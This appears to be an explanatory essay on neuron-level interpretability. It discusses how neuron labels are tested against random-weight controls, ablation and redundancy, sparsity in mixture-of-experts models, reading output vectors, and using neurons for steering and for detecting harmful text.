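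Another approach is to generate inputs that fit a proposed label and check whether they activate the neuron, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does. According to the paper, relying on the inputs that activate a neuron most is a problem because every neuron has such inputs, including neurons with no clear function. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions in a similar way, and also by having a model predict activations.

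A label that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly may still not describe the neuron's effect. Shone and Dunlap point out that Choi and colleagues' label for the neuron that promotes "John" doesn't mention the name. *ADAG* (2026) writes a separate description of what each neuron contributes to the output.

Inexact labels can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons chosen partly by their top texts and automatic labels to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

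Some researchers have stopped labelling units one by one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a whole vector from the residual stream in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The description has to preserve enough information to rebuild the vector, but the training doesn't directly require it to be true.

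The choice of dataset remains a problem for all these methods. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a November 2026 reply to the work at Goodfire, argues that this choice determines how interpretable neurons appear. Interpretability research aims partly to anticipate what a model will do in unexpected situations, where a label based on ordinary text may not hold.

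### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same kind of check for neural networks. The researcher applies the whole method to a system that can't contain what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the results look just as good, they aren't evidence that the trained network learned anything.

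In one experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer of BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than those copies. Random layers still turn different words into different vectors, so a classifier can learn to recognize words like "awful" even when BERT itself is untrained.

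Neuron labels have the same problem. A neuron in an untrained language model may happen to respond most to "Thursday". A label naming that word could predict the neuron's activations well, even though training didn't give the neuron that role.

To compare a label's score with such controls, the researcher calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

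Suppose a neuron's label scores 0.70, and the researcher uses the same method to label 20 random directions in the layer. If three of them score 0.70 or more, p is 4/21, or 0.19, so the neuron's score isn't unusual. If none do, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. That is weak evidence if the researcher labelled all 14,336 neurons in a block and reported the most convincing one, because about 700 would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

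If a neuron's label scores higher than labels for random directions, the neuron is easier to label than a typical mixture of neurons, but this may be only because it is active less often. If the label also scores higher than labels for neurons in untrained networks, training probably produced the role it describes, although some other direction might have a clearer role. Comparing the label with one taken from another neuron is too easy a test. In Huang and colleagues' test, these swapped labels had an average F1 of zero, so even poor labels beat them.

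### Checking a neuron that stands out

The following steps would test the "ferry neuron":

1. Collect its strongest activations separately from several datasets, such as web pages, conversations, computer code and text in another language. For a gated neuron, do this for both signs.
2. Divide the range from zero to the strongest activation into ten equal bands, and read a few random texts from each. Note where ferries stop being the common theme.
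3. Write a label precise enough to be wrong, such as "ferries, but not other ships". Have a person or model who hasn't seen the activations use it to predict them on new texts. Include random texts, texts about ferries and near misses, such as texts about cruise ships and bridges. Report the correlation on the random texts and, for a stated threshold, precision and recall.
4. Repeat the procedure for at least 20 random directions and for neurons in untrained copies of the model. Use the same texts and the same number of attempts at a label, since the best of 25 attempts will score higher than a single one.

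Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that every neuron has one correct label, because some respond to several things and others to patterns that have no name. A label with stated limits, such as "ferries, in English web pages, at activations above 4", is therefore often more accurate than a single word.

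## What a neuron contributes to the output

Even an accurate label for the ferry neuron would describe only what activates it, not how it affects the model's next word. A heatmap also shows only activations, so a neuron with a bright cell may have almost no effect on the output, while one with a dim cell may determine it.

### Activation times outgoing weight

Suppose the digit classifier is looking at a 7 that could be mistaken for a 1. Two of its hidden neurons have these values:

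| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 8 | 0.5 |
| Weight to the digit 7 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Weight to the digit 1 | 0.02 | −1 |
| Added to the score for 7 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Added to the score for 1 | 0.16 | −0.5 |

On a colour scale from 0 to 8, A is as bright as possible and B looks almost inactive. But B raises the score for 7 by 2 relative to the score for 1, while A lowers it by 0.08. With softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so B multiplies the odds of 7 against 1 by about 7.4 and A by 0.92.

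Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector corrects for differences in scale, but the result doesn't always show how much the neuron affects the probabilities. A third neuron might have an activation of 8 and a weight of 5 to every digit. It would add 40 to all ten scores, so the differences between them, and therefore the probabilities, would stay the same.

To show effects in a heatmap, the programmer has to choose an output, such as the lead of 7 over 1, and colour each cell by

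contribution = activation × (weight to 7 − weight to 1)

A language model has no single weight from a neuron to a word, because later layers process what the neuron adds. The programmer can instead calculate g, a list of how fast the chosen score rises with each entry of the residual stream, and use

contribution ≈ activation × (output vector · g)

This is only an estimate, since g changes with the activation. Arora and colleagues used similar estimates to choose the neurons in their circuits. The post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a small test in Gemma-2-2B. Comparing activations across prompts often revealed clear roles, such as tracking an entity, when only neurons with large effects were included. The project took about 20 hours, so it's more a suggestion for drawing heatmaps than firm evidence.

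### Ablation and redundancy

Ablation measures a neuron's effect on the output by replacing its activation with a fixed value and running the rest of the network again. The fixed value is usually zero or the neuron's average activation, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every image and its weight to the output for the digit 7 is 0.4. Setting its activation to zero lowers the score for 7 by 2 on every image, while setting it to the average changes nothing because the average is also 5.

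In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing channels in their convolutional networks with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU neuron often outputs 0. If a neuron outputs 10 on a tenth of all images and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never outputs. Setting it to 1 makes it slightly active on the 90% of images where it would normally output 0. These errors could add up when many neurons are ablated together, as they were in this test.

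With either choice, redundancy can hide a neuron's importance. Suppose the correct output, 7, leads by 3, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves 7 ahead by 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both puts 7 behind by 1. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time and counted correct answers would conclude that neither mattered.

Dropout encourages this kind of redundancy, because the network has to keep working while random neurons are missing. The TensorFlow tutorial's digit classifier drops a fifth of its hidden neurons at each training step. If three neurons carry the same information, the chance of losing all three in the same step is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that removing up to that share of neurons hardly lowered accuracy on the training images. Ablating a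 single neuron in such a network will therefore usually have little effect, whatever the neuron does.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

In an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity for one class, such as 7s, was only weakly related to its importance. They compared each neuron's class selectivity index with the rise in test loss after its removal. The rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 would mean that the most selective neurons were always the most important. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect on the loss when removed.

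In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (correlation −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective channels again mattered no more than the others.

The selectivity index is a poor score, but Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much information an activation carries about the class and counts information about several classes. They concluded that highly selective neurons may even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers. They tested selectivity only for classes, and noted that the result might not hold for simpler features.

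Other experiments suggest that heavy reliance on single neurons can be a sign of poor generalisation. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as neurons were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that did worst.

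### Damage to particular classes

Test loss averages over every class, so removing a neuron that responds to beds can make a network much worse at recognizing bedrooms without changing the average much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018).

Removing a channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, but together these two losses lower the average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

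Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If removing a channel changed 8% of the answers at random, equally often for better and for worse, the worst-hit class would still lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy. As a control, they also removed random directions by rotating the layer's activations, setting one rotated entry to zero and reversing the rotation. This typically did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real channel, so chance doesn't explain the result. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched what the channels responded to.

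Zhou and colleagues agreed that a channel's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. Removing more selective channels reduced average accuracy slightly less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. A classifier given only measurements such as selectivity correctly predicted that class for 38–39% of the channels in networks it hadn't been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

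No single channel held all the information about a class, though. Removing the five channels that mattered most for a class cut its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten cut it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. Adding dropout to this layer spread the information further, so removing any one channel did less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer channels matched a recognisable concept.

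*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review covering work by Morcos and colleagues, raises the question of what predicts a neuron's importance. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a channel's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

#### Does a network need selective neurons?

Ablation tests a trained network, so it can't show whether another network could work without selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point and suggests that redundancy may be why ablation studies disagree. For example, selectivity looked useless in studies that removed neurons one at a time but helpful in studies that removed many together.

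A better test is to change the training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective to discourage class selectivity. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. This is consistent with the bed result, because a network that happens to learn a bed channel can depend on it even if another network recognises bedrooms without one.

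### Silencing most of a language model

Tigges and colleagues used ablation to find out how many activations a language model needs at once. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each layer of this model also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

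The experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations, set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2 before, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058 and lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model's abilities modest. But Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders also applies here, because reversing a small rise in loss can take a lot of training.

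The silenced neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could permanently lose 92% of its neurons. But brightness is a better guide to a neuron's contribution than neurons A and B might suggest. The researchers ranked neurons by activation strength alone, ignoring their output vectors, and the strongest 8% still accounted for most of the neurons' effect on the output. In a 64 by 64 heatmap of the chosen experts, those would be the 320 most vivid cells, enough to fill five rows.

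They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These results support looking first at the activations at both ends of the colour scale.

#### What an average can hide

The youth hostel example is a reason to be careful with the 2.9% figure. The loss could rise by 0.058 because predictions get slightly worse everywhere, or because they get much worse on a few tokens. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on each of them would rise by 5.8, making the right token about 330 times less likely. Breaking the loss down by kind of text would show which neurons with weak activations matter for rare tasks.

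#### One main function per neuron

In the second part of the study, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does when it's strongly active. They traced the neuron's connections instead of judging whether the texts that activate it look alike. For each strong activation, they identified which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes.

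Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

This method avoids part of the argument over what counts as one concept. A neuron can serve the same purpose in two texts that look unrelated to a reader. Someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and a looser standard gives fewer modes. The claim about "most neurons" is also weaker than the claim about 90% of poles in Cammarata's essay, and it concerns the neuron's connections rather than the subjects of the texts.

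#### Testing the descriptions

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles passages that make the neuron fire, so even a vague description can pass.

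As with the monarch and face detectors, the accuracy is also less informative if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The neuron would then fire in only 16% of the passages the judge picks out.

The simulation test resembles the ablation score that Bills and colleagues defined. It measures how much of the damage from ablation is repaired by activations that a model predicts from the description:

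share repaired = (loss after ablation − loss with predictions) / (loss after ablation − lowest achievable loss)

The result was 73%. Because of the last term, this score counts only damage that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and the lowest achievable loss was 2.02, a score of 73% would mean bringing the loss down to about 2.04, which would repair 58% of the total damage.

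This test is stricter than correlation because it gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output. However, it covers only strong activations, which the descriptions fit best.

A third test was to write new text from the descriptions. The resulting passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the descriptions only listed a few top texts, so it's good evidence that they capture what drives the neurons. It's weaker evidence that they include everything that drives them.

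### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, with ordinary MLP blocks, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study searched for the smallest share of neurons that kept the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose by a factor of about 20 (36 × 21.5/37.9).

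| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | About 4.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | About 3.7 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | About 2.7 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | About 1.8 times |

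The last column adjusts for the different ranges of size. The families still differ a good deal, so Gemma's twentyfold rise isn't a general rule.

Part of the rise may come from the study setting its limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This probably explains only a small part of the twentyfold difference.

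A rising count doesn't show that individual neurons are harder to read. If large models have separate neurons for particular kinds of car, as Cammarata found in image networks, they will use more neurons to represent the same scene in more detail. But a rising count does make the model as a whole harder to follow, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token, even if all of them are accurate. A single task may involve far fewer neurons, as in the circuits of about 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

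#### The shared expert and the router

The figure of 7.8% also leaves out neurons that Tigges and colleagues never silenced. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. The share rises so much because the shared expert's neurons, roughly 500 per layer by this arithmetic, all stay on:

(320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. This is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed, so the basic finding holds, though the result is less striking.

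The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so if those are mostly numbers, every neuron in the expert will seem to specialise in numbers. inneratom-ai tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by grouping the tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

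This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on that model.

### What text the tests used

testingthewaters objected that results from ordinary text may not hold in unexpected situations. The post proposes testing several other kinds:

- patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process whose state is partly hidden
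- strings of random words
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- prompts written to get around a model's safeguards

Each of these could change both the sparsity results and the descriptions. Silencing a neuron that is weakly active on web pages would hardly affect the loss there, but the neuron might be essential when a model has to learn a new pattern. The post also suggests, as a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

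The objection includes no evidence that neurons behave differently on such text. Researchers could check this by rerunning the tests on these prompts.

### Reading output vectors

Tigges and colleagues traced a neuron's connections in both directions, while Shone and Dunlap focused on what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron can only add or subtract its output vector, w, so it has just two direct effects, even if a hundred unrelated inputs activate it.

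They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to turn w into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying a vector by that matrix shows which words the vector tends to promote later on.

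Shone and Dunlap used the lens to look for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once, and found them in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron with unrelated triggers can still add only one concept, as the "John" neuron does by contributing the same name each time.

Whether such a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether the label describes its inputs or its output. Labeling the output may be more useful to someone reading a heatmap, because the activation shows that the neuron is promoting "John" but not whether the text is about software or scripture.

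The 1% figure depends on how well the lens works. If the lens detects only the stronger of two concepts in a vector, the neuron will seem to add only one concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens's average. They built an improved version that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also filters out words that appear in the readout for no good reason. Repeating the count with the improved lens would show how much the figure depends on the lens used.

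#### The same meaning in different layers

When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They were testing a suggestion from earlier work that a model represents a concept differently in different layers, in which case a vector that means "John" in layer 28 might mean something else in layer 10.

This makes heatmaps of different layers easier to compare. If two neurons in different layers have similar output vectors, a programmer can reasonably treat them as adding similar things. Neuron 2,760 in one layer is still unrelated to neuron 2,760 in the next.

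### Facts spread over readable neurons

Redundancy also appears when a language model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 and 40 neurons each contribute 0.1 to that lead. Ablating one leaves a lead of 3.9, so the model still answers correctly, and you couldn't tell from its answer that the neuron was involved.

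Shone and Dunlap found that when a model's recall of a fact is spread across many neurons, those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several interpretable paths. Researchers had previously taken this kind of spreading as a reason to stop analyzing neurons.

Hinton's family-tree network was similar. It represented each person as a pattern across many neurons, but Hinton could describe the roles of some of those neurons in words. A fact in a language model can likewise depend on neurons whose roles a person can describe, even if no single neuron is dedicated to that fact.

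The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as related. Texas, Dallas and state capitals are clearly related to Austin. A looser standard would also include cities, the United States and government, and a fair number of randomly chosen neurons might then pass. Labelling random neurons from the same layers as well, without telling the judge which are which, would show how much of the apparent readability is due to chance.

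### Detection and steering

If output vectors have stable meanings, they should be useful for changing a model's behaviour. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. A researcher can steer the model by adding the neuron's output vector in every context.

A steering vector normally has to be learned from examples. Shone and Dunlap instead chose neurons based on the texts that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions, and the words their output vectors promote. Steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

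They did less well as detectors of harmful text, where trained classifiers usually beat them. One likely reason is that a detector has to respond to every form of harmful text, and the neuron scores in earlier studies often had high precision but poor recall. Steering, by contrast, needs only a vector that pushes in the right direction.

*Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned online project, steered all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B one at a time, pushing each up and then down and asking the model who it was. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus." It named someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%.

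These pushes were each between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, whereas a neuron normally adds only one of thousands of contributions. A smaller push might have a different effect, not just a weaker one, since in Hewitt's experiment one vector steered a model towards different tasks at different strengths. The project also used a single question, and a language model assigned the labels without any human checks. Pushing the model by the same amount in random directions would show how many of these characters depend on the neurons and how many appear with any push of this size.
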